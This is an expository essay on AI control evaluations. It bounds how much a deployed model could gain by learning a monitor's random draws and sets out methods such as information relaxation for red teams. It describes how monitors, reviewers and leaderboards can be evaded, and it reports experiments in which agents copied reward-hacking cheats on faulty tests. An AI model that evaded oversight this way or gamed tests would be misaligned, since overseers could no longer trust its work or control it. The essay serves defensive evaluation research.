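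In practice, such programs average the squares of many totals. This reduces the error, but Woodruff and Zhou show that a similar attack can still inflate the estimate by a factor of order √n, where n is the number of addresses.

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, settled how many queries a sketch with k weighted sums can reliably answer when it estimates the length of a vector to a fixed accuracy. With suitable random weights, that number grows exponentially with k if all the queries are written in advance. An attacker that reacts to the answers needs only about k² queries, apart from a logarithmic factor, to find a stretch in which close to half the answers are wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin for a yes-or-no question. A test with preset queries could therefore use far more queries than the attack and still find no fault.

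In the attack, each query mixes a signal with random noise. The attacker knows what noise it added and looks for components of the noise that tend to go with the answer "large". These are clues to the directions in which the sketch confuses noise with signal. The attacker then shifts more of the noise into those directions and repeats this until the answers fail. As long as the weights stay the same, the attack works even if the program that gives the answers has unlimited computing power, knows the attack in full and changes its method after every query.

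Attacks also exist for other kinds of sketch. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2024) broke sketches that count the nonzero entries in a list (*A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches*). Their attack needs roughly r^8 queries for a sketch with r weighted sums. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) gives an attack on sketches with whole-number weights. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in r and in the logarithm of the list's length.

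The simplest case in the 2024 work is a sketch that records only r hidden entries of the list. The attacker gradually learns which entries these are and sets them to zero in its later queries. The sketch then contains nothing useful about the other entries. An auditor who picked 50 accounts at random on the first day and checked only those for years would have the same weakness, because a clerk who noticed which mistakes came back for correction could eventually change the other accounts without the auditor noticing.

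In all these attacks, the attacker gets an answer to every query and can ask without penalty. A deployed model would usually get less feedback from its actions, and the less information each piece of feedback carried, the longer it would take to learn.

### Redrawing and its limits

The guards can limit what the intruder gains from learning by redrawing before it has learned much. If they redraw which warehouse to leave uncovered every ten nights, an intruder that learns by trying averages 16.5 break-ins in 30 nights, compared with 25.5 if they never redraw. The average falls to nine if they redraw every five nights and 4.5 if they redraw every other night. They must redraw every night to bring it down to three, the average for an intruder with a fixed plan. Redrawing also helps only if the intruder has to act before it sees the result. If it can watch the guards take up their positions each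 evening before choosing a warehouse, it gets in every night however often they redraw.

For programs that summarise data, redrawing usually takes extra memory. In Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' method, called sketch switching, the program keeps several independent sketches. It gives the same answer until the true value has changed noticeably, then switches to a sketch whose draws it has not yet exposed. A count that can only grow doubles about 20 times between one and a million, so a program that needs to be right only to within a factor of two can manage with about 20 sketches. If people can also delete data, the count may rise and fall any number of times, and the program can run out of unused sketches.

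Another option is to reveal less about each draw. Cohen and Stemmer compare the two defences for the same total memory. A program that uses a fresh sketch for every query can answer about k queries that react to earlier answers. One that reuses its sketches but adds carefully chosen noise to its answers can handle about k². Cohen and Stemmer's attack shows that no method of answering can do better than this with fixed weights.

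A new draw may also be useless without the old records, because a newly drawn sketch has no information about data that arrived before it. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping the old sketch and starting a new one beside it. The program answers most queries using the new sketch and a running guess about the earlier data. It uses the old sketch to check these answers and correct any that are too far off, and each correction improves the guess. Only a limited number of corrections are needed, so the old sketch's draws stay mostly hidden. For the sum of squares, this method works even when people can delete data, and it needs almost no more memory than a sketch designed for data fixed in advance.

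That result is encouraging for defenders, but it depends on the mathematics of one kind of summary. Woodruff and Zhou mention a ship whose radar has to keep the same pattern of measurements, because changing the pattern would upset its calibration. An attacker that watches how the ship manoeuvres may be able to infer what the radar has picked up. A company that uses AI models will probably have draws of both sorts. It can easily make a new random choice of which of tomorrow's changes a person will read. But if it assigned its reviewers to projects at random, or trained its monitor from a random starting point, a new draw means reorganising the staff or training the monitor again. Where that isn't practical, the evaluators need to tell the red team the result or let it discover the result as a deployed model could.

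## How much an attacker can gain from feedback

An attacker that faces a kept draw can gain only from what its feedback reveals about the draw. A short proof shows that if the feedback can take M different forms, a learning attacker's chance of success is at most M times that of the best fixed plan. One yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the chance, and k bits can multiply it by at most 2^k. A red team that has tested only fixed plans can use this result to calculate an upper bound on a learning attacker's chance of success, if it knows how much feedback a deployed model would get.

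Suppose guards pick one of ten warehouses at random to leave permanently unguarded, and an intruder has a single attempt. Any fixed plan succeeds 10% of the time. If a bribed clerk tells the intruder whether the unguarded warehouse is among the first five, the intruder can choose from the five remaining candidates and succeed 20% of the time. No other yes-or-no question would raise the chance further.

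### Counting transcripts

To prove the limit, take an attacker that makes no random choices of its own. Its transcript then determines everything it does, so each possible transcript y has one sequence of actions a(y) to go with it. The attacker succeeds with transcript y only if the hidden facts D produce that transcript and the actions a(y) work against D. The chance that both happen is no greater than the chance that a(y) works against D. But a(y), taken alone, is a fixed plan, so it works with probability at most β, the success rate of the best fixed plan. Adding up over all M transcripts gives:

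P(success) = Σ P(the transcript is y and a(y) works) ≤ Σ P(a(y) works) ≤ M × β

The limit also holds for an attacker that makes random choices, because such an attacker is a random mixture of deterministic ones. The same sum with harm in place of success gives R ≤ M × F, as long as harm is never negative.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved this for a problem in statistics in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst who repeatedly tests the same data, choosing each test based on the last result, will eventually find a pattern that exists in the sample but not in the population. Here the sample is the kept draw and the analyst is the learning attacker, though usually an unintentional one.

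M includes only transcripts that can occur. An intruder that tries one warehouse after another until it gets in has ten possible transcripts, one for each place the gap might be. The best fixed plan averages three break-ins in 30 nights, so the limit is ten times that, or 30. This intruder averages 25.5. In the earlier example with two reviewers, the feedback on the first change can take two forms and F is 1, so the limit is 2. The best strategy achieves 1.5.

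In other cases the attacker reaches the limit exactly. The clerk's single bit raised the intruder's chance from 10% to 20%. If the clerk names the warehouse instead, there are ten possible answers, or log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, and the chance rises to 100%. Any yes-or-no question that could get either answer is as good as any other. For example, if the intruder asks whether the open warehouse is number 4, the answer is yes one time in ten, and the intruder is then sure to get in. The other nine times the intruder picks one of the remaining nine warehouses and has a one in nine chance, which adds another 10% and brings the total to 20% again.

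When the best fixed plan is already fairly good, the limit stops being useful after a few bits of feedback. If that plan succeeds 2% of the time, six bits raise the limit to 128%, which rules nothing out, and a model that works for months could easily collect six bits. The limit is still useful when the attacker has to guess a 128-bit key. Even after 40 bits of feedback, the chance of guessing the key in one try is at most 1 in 2^88.

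### Weighing feedback instead of counting it

Counting possible transcripts treats all feedback as useful. Before its 30th attempt, an intruder has seen 29 results, which allow about 537 million possible transcripts. But if the guards draw afresh each night, the intruder gains nothing from those results. Two finer measures account for how the feedback depends on the secret.

Dwork and colleagues define max-information as the smallest k such that no feedback makes any value of the secret more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) explain in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* that an analyst can treat the feedback as if it were independent of the data after correcting by a factor of 2^k. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false discovery, and whose choice of test carries two bits of max-information about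 the data, should demand significance at the 1.25% level. A developer who accepts a 1% risk and expects a deployed model to receive three bits could make the same correction by requiring that the best fixed plan succeed no more than once in 800 attempts.

Max-information can be too pessimistic because it depends on the most revealing answer, however rare that answer is. When the intruder asks about warehouse 4, a yes raises that warehouse's probability from 10% to 100%. The max-information is therefore 3.3 bits and the ceiling is 100%, although the intruder succeeds only 20% of the time. Dwork and colleagues also define an approximate version, which ignores events with a small total probability and adds that probability to the ceiling.

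Maximal leakage, which Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, applied to the same problem, gives the right answer here. Measured in bits, it is:

L = log2 of the sum, over all feedback y, of (max over d of P(y | d))

For each form the feedback can take, some secret d makes it most likely. The sum of these highest probabilities is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the chance of success. Each answer to the question about warehouse 4 is certain for some position of the gap, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the ceiling is 20%. If the clerk answers wrongly a quarter of the time, the sum falls to 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 and the ceiling to 15%. The ceiling is also 15% if the clerk is always right but half the answers get lost, because the three forms of feedback (yes, no and silence) then contribute 0.5 each. If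 the secret is drawn afresh each night, the record of past nights is equally likely whatever tonight's draw is, so the sum is 1 and the intruder gains nothing.

Esposito and colleagues point out that maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible feedback values, so the counting limit follows from theirs. Maximal leakage also never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible secrets. With ten warehouses, feedback can multiply a single attempt's chance of success by at most ten.

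Mutual information, the usual measure in information theory, would understate the danger. The question about warehouse 4 yields only 0.47 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, but it still doubles the intruder's chance. Dwork and colleagues warn that a limit on mutual information doesn't guarantee that very unlikely events stay very unlikely.

Total leakage is at most the sum of the leakage from each round, so if no round can leak more than one bit, n rounds leak at most n bits. Analysing the transcript can't increase the total. A more capable model may make better use of its transcript than a less capable one, but the n-bit limit applies even to the best possible use.

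### When the first alarm ends everything

In one case the limit shows that learning adds nothing, even against kept draws. Suppose a deployed model's only feedback is whether an alarm has sounded, and the company shuts the model down for good at the first alarm. Whenever the model still has a choice to make, its only possible history is that no alarm has sounded, so its strategy needs only one row for each step. Those rows, in order, form a fixed plan that does exactly what the strategy does until an alarm sounds, after which neither can do anything. So M is 1 and R equals F. This is why an intruder whom the guards arrest after its first failure averages only three break-ins against a kept draw, the same as a fixed plan.

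The model does learn something when no alarm is raised. Suppose the company assigns it one of two reviewers at random, one who catches half of all harmful changes and one who catches none. After five harmful changes without an alarm, the odds are 32 to 1 that it has the reviewer who catches none, and it could reasonably take bigger risks. But it gets to a sixth change only if the first five have passed, so it could have worked this out before it started and made a fixed plan that begins with small harmful changes and ends with large ones.

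The red team does have to test the whole sequence of changes, because in deployment the same reviewer checks all of them. A single harmful change gets past a randomly chosen reviewer 75% of the time, and six in a row get past the same reviewer 51% of the time. Testers who tried one change at a time, with a new random reviewer for each, might underestimate the chance of all six passing as 0.75^6, or about 18%.

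The result also fails if the model sees any other feedback. If it can see which changes the reviewers merged, how long they took or what they wrote in their comments, many different histories are possible without an alarm, so M is no longer 1.

A company may also find it impractical to shut a model down for good at its first alarm, because honest work sets off alarms too. If a monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 actions, a perfectly honest model has a 63% chance of being shut down within 1,000 actions. Suppose the company instead tolerates three alarms in 1,000 rounds and shuts the model down at the fourth. What the model does now depends on the rounds in which the first three alarms sounded, if they sounded at all. The number of possibilities is:

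1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 = 166,667,501

That is about 167 million transcripts, or 27 bits. Tolerating one alarm gives 10 bits, and tolerating two gives 19. Dwork and colleagues use this count to analyse SparseValidate, a method that shows an analyst only whether each test on the data passed or failed, and stops after a set number of failures.

Statisticians can tolerate 27 bits because they can collect more data. With 10,000 records, the chance that a preset question gets an answer more than five percentage points off is at most about 4 × 10^−22. Multiplying that by 167 million still gives less than one in a trillion. A red team has no such margin, because to guarantee a risk below 1% with three tolerated alarms, it would have to show that the best fixed plan succeeds less than once in 17 billion attempts, which no practical test could do. The real gain from three alarms may be far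 smaller than the limit allows, but counting can't establish that. To find out, the evaluators would have to let the red team's attack react to the alarms and measure how well it does.

### Winning a competition by guessing

Machine-learning competitions are a good test of the bounding argument, because everyone knows the rules and only the answers are secret. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, gives competitors a list of items and withholds the correct labels. Each submission is a full list of labels. A public leaderboard shows how well it did on one part of the list, and the other part decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone could climb the public leaderboard with no knowledge of the subject:

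1. Write k lists of labels by tossing a coin for each item.
2. Submit every list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
4. For each item, take a majority vote among the lists that remain, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker doesn't need to know which ones. A random list gets about 2,000 of those 4,000 right, and the lists the attacker keeps get about 25 more right on average. Each of these lists is only slightly better than chance, but the vote combines hundreds of them. After 1,000 submissions, the vote should get about 61% of the public labels right. It does no better than chance on the other 8,000, because those labels didn't affect the scores.

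Someone who wrote 1,000 random lists in advance and took the best would expect a score of about 52.6%. A red team that got no scores back would therefore report much too low a figure, even if it knew every rule of the competition.

The false gain from k submissions scored on n labels grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. The number of possible feedback transcripts explains this rate. The attack uses one bit per submission, which is whether the list got at least half the labels right, so k submissions allow 2^k transcripts. A fixed list beats 50% by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2ε²n), and choosing a list based on the feedback can multiply this probability by up to 2^k. The product falls below 1 once ε passes about 0.59 × √(k/n), which puts the ceiling for 1,000 submissions near 79%. The attack scores well below that, but its gain over 50% grows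 at the same rate as the ceiling's.

Kaggle limited how often competitors could submit and rounded the scores to five decimal places. The rounding did nothing to stop this attack, because the scores of random lists typically differ from 50% by nearly one percentage point. Blum and Hardt proposed a different rule, the Ladder. It shows a competitor a new score only if the submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score.

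The reasoning is the same as for tolerated alarms. With a margin of five percentage points, a score can improve only about 20 times, so the whole transcript consists of the few submissions that improved it and their scores. By Blum and Hardt's formula, 1,000 submissions produce at most about 360 bits of feedback, and a million produce at most about 580. Exact scores on 4,000 labels could carry 12 bits per submission.

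In simulations, Blum and Hardt tested the majority attack against a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The attack gained no more than picking the best of k random lists would. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest. The rankings barely changed, so the limit would have had little effect on honest competitors. Those competitors had hardly overfitted under Kaggle's own rule, which suggests that few of them were attacking it.

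Against the Ladder, the majority attack soon stops getting feedback, because a random list rarely beats the best score so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a better attack, the shifted majority attack, which uses some easy items whose labels the attacker already knows. The attacker can start with wrong answers to these and correct a few at a time, until a submission is good enough to bring up a new score. It can then subtract the known contribution of the corrections to see how well the random part did. The Ladder still limits the number of new scores, but the attacker learns something useful from each.

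Hardt measured a leaderboard's error against how well the best submission would do on fresh data. If a leaderboard's new scores stay close to the submissions' results on the n scored labels, it cannot guarantee an error much smaller than n^(−1/3). Hardt's replacement, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the score it shows, which reduces the error to about n^(−0.4). For a million labels, these errors are 1% and 0.4%, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations of the plain majority attack, noise of about 3/√n, or five percentage points for 4,000 labels, removed most of the attacker's gain. Hardt did not simulate the shifted version.

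A developer who relies on limited feedback has the same problem, because the model can choose actions whose consequences are informative. The developer should count the feedback that a model could provoke, which may be far more than an honest model ever gets.

### Copies that share what they learn

Blum and Hardt note that a separate Ladder for each team works only if nobody competes under several accounts. Otherwise the organiser needs a stricter version that limits the leaderboard as a whole. A company that runs many copies of one model has the same problem, because when an alarm stops one copy, the others may still be able to read its notes.

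Suppose a monitor ignores one of ten folders, which the company picked at random at the start of the month. The company runs 100 copies of a model, each of which can make ten harmful changes, and it shuts down any copy that sets off an alarm. If the copies share no information, they make 100 harmful changes in total on average. If they work one after another and keep a shared record, each copy can avoid the folders where earlier ones got caught. On average, 4.5 copies are shut down before one finds the ignored folder. That copy and all later ones make ten harmful changes each, for an average total of 955.

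A red team that tested one copy would measure an average of one harmful change. Multiplying that by 100 copies would give an estimate of 100, but the true average is nearly ten times as high. If the first alarm stopped all the copies, the average would be 100. The result about single alarms therefore holds for a group only if one alarm stops every copy that could learn from it.

Misconduct has already spread between AI agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent's way of cheating reached others through a shared library that stored every accepted proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly misconduct spreads this way, because in one incident the agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to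 cheat.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested cause and effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, often marked as accepted or rejected. Vaid had usually planted the first cheat in this record.

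Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating rates varied considerably between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

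Some of this could be inference. An accepted cheat is evidence of what the checker lets through, and agents could use the same information without seeing a cheat. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

But rejecting a cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. If they had only been inferring what the reviewer would accept, a rejection should have deterred them, so at least some were probably imitating what they saw. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and also that the record shows them how to cheat, since it includes working code that passes the faulty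 test.

Imitation affects how many agents attack, but it doesn't increase the most an attacker can achieve, because an informed red team could know the copied trick from the start. Only 7% of lone agents cheated in Vaid's first experiment, and a developer who relied on that figure would badly underestimate cheating in a team. A control evaluation avoids this mistake if it assumes that every copy attacks from the outset.

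The habit did not always last. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent did the second problem with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so other kinds of misconduct may spread more or less easily. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record, instead of labeling it, would stop other agents from copying it.

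## Telling the red team the draws as well

A developer who cannot say how much feedback a deployed model will get can instead tell the red team the draws before the test starts. The testers would then already know anything the model could later find out about the draws. The most harm the testers could do is C, the clairvoyant value, which is never below R.

Operations researchers call this technique information relaxation. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed it in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* for sequences of decisions under uncertainty, and the mathematician L. C. G. Rogers independently proposed a similar method. It helps show whether a rule of thumb is good enough. A shop can simulate its rule for ordering stock to see what it costs, but the simulation doesn't show whether a cleverer rule would cost much less. So Brown and colleagues also calculate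 what a manager who knew all future demand in advance could achieve. No real manager can do better, so if the rule of thumb comes close, the shop can stop looking for a better one.

In a control evaluation, the best attack testers find without knowing the draws takes the place of the rule of thumb. Suppose it does four units of harm on average, and the best possible attack by testers who know the draws does five. R is then between four and five, whatever the deployed model learns. If the two figures are far apart, the comparison can still be useful. In one stock-ordering problem, Brown and colleagues compared the clairvoyant manager's orders with those of their rule, noticed that the rule bought too much when demand might soon fall, and improved the rule. Evaluators could likewise check which draws the better-informed testers used.

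The best attack is also easier to find with the draws than without them. An attacker who already knows how the reviewers will respond to 50 actions needs only a list of those actions, instead of a table with about 10^15 rows. Brown and colleagues therefore generate many random scenarios, solve each as an ordinary planning problem, and average the results.

Haugh and Wang extended the method to contests between two sides. They fix one side's strategy, give the other side more information than the rules allow, and work out its best reply. This suits a control evaluation, where the protocol is already fixed.

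In one of Haugh and Wang's examples, two players each choose between two options, and the defender pays the attacker an amount that depends on both choices. The choices also affect the odds of which second game follows, one worth 10 to the attacker or one that costs the attacker 10. If both sides play perfectly, the attacker gains 5 on average. Haugh and Wang gave the defender a slightly wrong mix in the first game, 60–40 instead of 75–25, and the attacker's best reply gains 5.6 on average. If the attacker also knows in advance the random number that determines the second game, the average gain rises to about 8.0. This is a valid upper bound on what an attacker without that knowledge can gain, but it is more than 40% above the actual maximum of 5.6.

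### How loose the ceiling can be

The upper bound can be much looser than that. Against the guards who draw afresh each night, a red team that knew the draws would get in on all 30 nights instead of three, and would report that the guards were useless.

Any protocol that relies on a secret looks worthless once the testers know the secret. For example, if a person reads a random one in twenty of a model's changes, testers who know which changes the person will read put the harm in the others. They could do this just as easily if the person read half of all the changes, so the test can't show the developer whether more reviewing is worth the money.

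Brown and Smith (2022), in a review also titled *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, measured the slack for a shop that orders stock over five periods. A manager who knew the demand in advance would order exactly what customers were going to buy, an average of 124 units at $2 each, and spend $248 on average. Since the shop wants low costs, this figure is a floor instead of a ceiling. If demand in the busier periods typically strays from its average of 40 by about six units, the best real policy costs $294, and the floor is 84% of that. If demand strays by about 40 units, the best real policy costs $607, and the floor is still $248, or 41% of the real cost.

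The bound is loosest where uncertainty matters most, because the clairvoyant manager, who knows every draw in advance, faces no uncertainty. A clairvoyant red team is therefore most misleading about the protocols that make the best use of random draws. This affects more than a few odd cases, since Balseiro and Brown (2019) note in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* that perfect information is quite valuable in many problems.

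### Charging for forbidden knowledge

Brown and colleagues tighten the ceiling by making the clairvoyant decision-maker pay for using information that nobody should have yet. In the notation used earlier, let z(a, D) be a penalty that depends on the attacker's actions a and the hidden facts D. The penalty must not cost an ordinary attacker anything on average, so E[z(s, D)] must be zero or less for every strategy s that uses only its own history. Then:

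R ≤ E[max over a of (H(a, D) − z(a, D))]

The proof starts with the best ordinary strategy, which does R harm on average and still scores at least R after the penalty. A clairvoyant attacker could copy that strategy, so the attacker's best score after the penalty is also at least R.

Evaluators can build such a penalty from any way of scoring what happens in a round. The penalty is the actual score minus the average that an attacker without foresight would have expected. For the guards who draw afresh, they could subtract 0.9 from an intruder's total for each break-in and add 0.1 for each failure. An ordinary intruder gets in one night in ten, so these adjustments cancel out. A clairvoyant intruder gets in every night but keeps only 0.1 each time, for a total of 3 over 30 nights, which is exactly the right answer.

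When the attacker can learn, the penalty must not apply to anything it could have learned by the time it acts. In the earlier example with two harmful changes and two reviewers, one of them careless, an ordinary model gets 1.5 changes through on average and a clairvoyant one gets 2. Evaluators could subtract 0.5 from the score if the first change passes and add 0.5 if the reviewer catches it. They shouldn't adjust the score for the second change, because by then an ordinary model also knows which reviewer is careless. A clairvoyant model then scores 1.5 whether it gets both changes through or deliberately fails with the first and gets only the second through.

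Brown and colleagues proved that some penalty always lowers the ceiling to exactly R. Their formula for this ideal penalty uses the value of the best strategy at every stage, and evaluators who knew those values would not need a ceiling. In practice evaluators have to guess them, but a rough guess can work well. For the shop with highly variable demand, Brown and Smith used a penalty that cancels only the benefit of knowing the current period's demand. It raised the floor from $248 to about $600, or 99% of the true cost. In the two-stage game, Haugh and Wang calculated the penalty as if the second games were worth 8 and −8 to the attacker instead of 10 and −10. This lowered the ceiling from about 8.0 to 5.82, compared with 5.6 using the correct values.

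A poor guess gives a valid bound that may be of little use. Haugh and Wang also studied a manufacturer who must dump waste at one of ten sites every night while an inspector visits one of them. If they pick the same site, the inspector detects the dumping with a probability between 50% and 95%, and detection on two nights in a row puts the manufacturer out of business. A manufacturer who knew the inspector's choices in advance could always dump elsewhere and stay in business forever, so without a penalty there is no upper bound.

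Haugh and Wang first based their penalties on the assumption that both sides pick sites at random with equal odds. The bounds showed only that, with best play on both sides, the manufacturer would last between 128.8 and 365.5 nights on average. After they had twice improved both strategies and recalculated the penalties, the bounds were very tight. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (El Shar and Jiang, 2020) builds a similar cycle into a learning program. The program uses its current estimates as penalties, computes bounds from them, and uses those bounds to correct its next estimates.

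All of this requires the evaluators to know the odds. They can easily work out the right penalty for knowing which changes a random number generator will select. But nobody knows the odds that a reviewer will be tired on a given afternoon, so they can't calculate a fair penalty for knowing that.

### Telling the testers only some of the draws

Evaluators can also withhold some of the draws from the red team. Brown and Smith show that, for a given penalty, revealing less never makes the ceiling looser. The obvious draws to reveal are the kept ones, since a deployed model could learn and reuse them. The red team doesn't need to know fresh draws in advance, because a deployed model won't know them either.

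For example, suppose a company has two sites with ten warehouses each. One site has a guard team for every warehouse. The other is one team short, and its guards draw lots each night to decide which warehouse to leave uncovered. The company tossed a coin to choose the understaffed site and has kept the result secret. Over 30 nights, an intruder with a fixed plan averages 1.5 break-ins. An intruder that learns can alternate between the sites until it gets in and then stay at that site, averaging about 2.2. A red team that knew which site was understaffed, but not the nightly draws, would average 3. If it also knew the draws, it would get in on all 30 nights.

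A ceiling of 3 is quite good when the true figure is 2.2, but the method does worse over short periods, when a deployed model has little time to learn. Over five nights, the learning intruder averages only 0.28 break-ins, while a red team that knows the site averages 0.5. Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2018) suggest a refinement in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, which studies a problem like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payout rates. They get one ceiling by giving the gambler only as many sample results from each machine as the gambler could have collected before the last play. The intruder would get the results of four practice attempts at each site, which lowers the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.34.

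### What a secret is worth against a learner

So far the protocol has been the same for every kind of attacker. But a defender who expects the attacker to learn may use a secret more sparingly. In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began to study this problem with repeated zero-sum games in which one side knows a secret and the other can learn about it only by watching the first side's moves.

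*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents a standard example as two small payoff tables, which would fit the following situation. A company has two warehouses, north and south, and tossed a coin to decide which would get a real camera and which a dummy. The guard knows where the real camera is. Each night the guard watches one of the two screens and an intruder enters one of the warehouses. The guard films the intruder only if both chose the warehouse with the real camera. Afterwards the intruder learns which screen the guard watched, but not whether there is any film.

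If there is only one night, the guard should watch the real camera. The intruder doesn't know which warehouse to avoid, so the guard succeeds half the time. If the guard keeps doing this on later nights, it reveals which camera is real. An intruder who has seen the guard watch the north screen will go south from then on, and the guard will never succeed again.

The guard can do better in the long run by ignoring the secret and tossing a coin each night to decide which screen to watch. Whichever warehouse the intruder enters, the camera there is real with probability 1/2 and the guard is watching it with probability 1/2, so the guard succeeds a quarter of the time. The guard's choices reveal nothing about the cameras, so the guard can keep this up indefinitely. An intruder who knew the secret from the start would always enter the warehouse with the dummy, and the guard would never succeed.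 The guard's chance of success is therefore 1/2 in a single night, 1/4 a night in the long run, and zero against an intruder who already knows the secret.

It might seem that the guard could do better by using the secret just occasionally. Aumann and Maschler's theorem shows how much this can achieve. Let p be the probability that the intruder gives to the real camera being in the north warehouse, and let u(p) be the best the defender can do per round while ignoring the secret. Here u(p) = p(1 − p). Anything the defender lets slip will move the intruder's estimate up or down, but the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the old one. The theorem gives the long-run value as:

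max of Σ λᵢ u(pᵢ), over all sets of estimates pᵢ and probabilities λᵢ with Σ λᵢ pᵢ = p

The defender can do no better than to reveal part of the secret at the start and then ignore the rest. The guard does best to reveal nothing. If the guard revealed enough to move the intruder's estimate from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, the guard's long-run success rate would fall from 1/4 to 3/16.

In other games, the side with the secret does better by revealing part of it. Renault describes one in which that side gets nothing in the long run if it uses the secret openly or ignores it, but can get 1 per round by partly revealing it. At the start, it picks one of two moves at random, with the secret determining which move is favoured by 3 to 1, and it repeats the chosen move in every round. The first move shifts the opponent's estimate of the probability of one of the two possible secrets from 50% to either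 75% or 25%. The estimate then stays there because later moves add no information.

Renault also gives a limit on how much better than the long-run value the informed side can do in a game of n rounds. To gain more than u(p) in a round, the guard has to act on the secret, and the more the guard's choice depends on it, the further the intruder's estimate shifts. But the estimate has to stay between 0 and 1, and at any moment its expected next value is its current one. It follows that the squares of all the shifts add up to at most 1/4 on average. The average size of a shift over n nights is then at most 1/(2√n), and the guard's success rate is at most:

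1/4 + 1/√n

The limit is 35% for 100 nights and 26% for 10,000. The actual advantage may fade faster. A guard who knows when the last night is can toss a coin until then and watch the real camera on that night, when the intruder can no longer exploit what it sees. This gives a success rate of 3/8 over two nights and 1/3 over three, well below the limit.

The intruder can hold the guard to getting film on about a quarter of the nights without knowing the guard's strategy. Renault shows that the intruder only needs to keep two tallies. One counts the nights on which the guard would have got film if the north camera were real, and the other does the same for the south camera. The intruder chooses its warehouse at random each night, adjusting the odds to stop either tally from growing much beyond a quarter of the nights. It doesn't need to know which camera is real and may never find out.

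The intruder also doesn't have to be the same one every night. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a series of players who each stay only briefly. If they can see all the past moves, Aumann and Maschler's result still holds. If they see the past only imperfectly, the secret can be worth more than against a single long-lived opponent. A developer who frequently replaced a model with a new copy might gain nothing if every copy could read a complete log.

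The theorem is about averages over many rounds. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of it to other scoring rules, as long as no finite number of rounds can affect the score. The same kind of formula still gives the most that the informed side can guarantee, but the other side may no longer be able to hold it to that amount. Neither result covers harm that a single round could cause, such as a disastrous break-in.

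The camera example also shows how the wrong red team can lead a developer to choose the wrong protocol. The table gives the average number of nights out of 100 on which the guard films the intruder. All three intruders know the guard's protocol.

| Guard's protocol | Intruder with no feedback | Intruder who sees the guard's past choices | Intruder told which camera is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the real camera | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
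| Toss a coin every night | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A red team whose attack got no feedback would recommend always watching the real camera, which is almost useless against an intruder who learns. A red team that knew where the real camera was would find both protocols equally worthless, and the developer might conclude that the guard was a waste of money. The evaluators would discover that tossing a coin is better only if they kept the location secret and let the attack react to what the guard does. Even if the guard uses the best protocol against each kind of intruder, in the long run an intruder with no feedback escapes the camera on two nights out of four, one who learns escapes on three, and one who knows the location escapes on all four.

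## Quirks of the monitor that a red team could find but may not

Even testers who can run a full copy of the monitor on their own computers may not know its systematic errors. Suppose the monitor is a model that gives each action a suspicion score, and the same action always gets the same score. It may score some harmful actions as harmless, perhaps because its training data contained nothing like them. Chance doesn't affect these errors once the monitor is built, so the testers could in principle find them all by scoring every possible action, but in practice there are too many to score. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 different 100-word texts.

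The testers then have full information about the monitor, but the premise that they find the best attack can still be false. The developer also can't treat an undiscovered error as a secret key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that a defender may keep a small secret from the testers if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A blind spot isn't easy to replace, because the developer would have to retrain the monitor to remove it, and an attacker may well be able to find it through queries.

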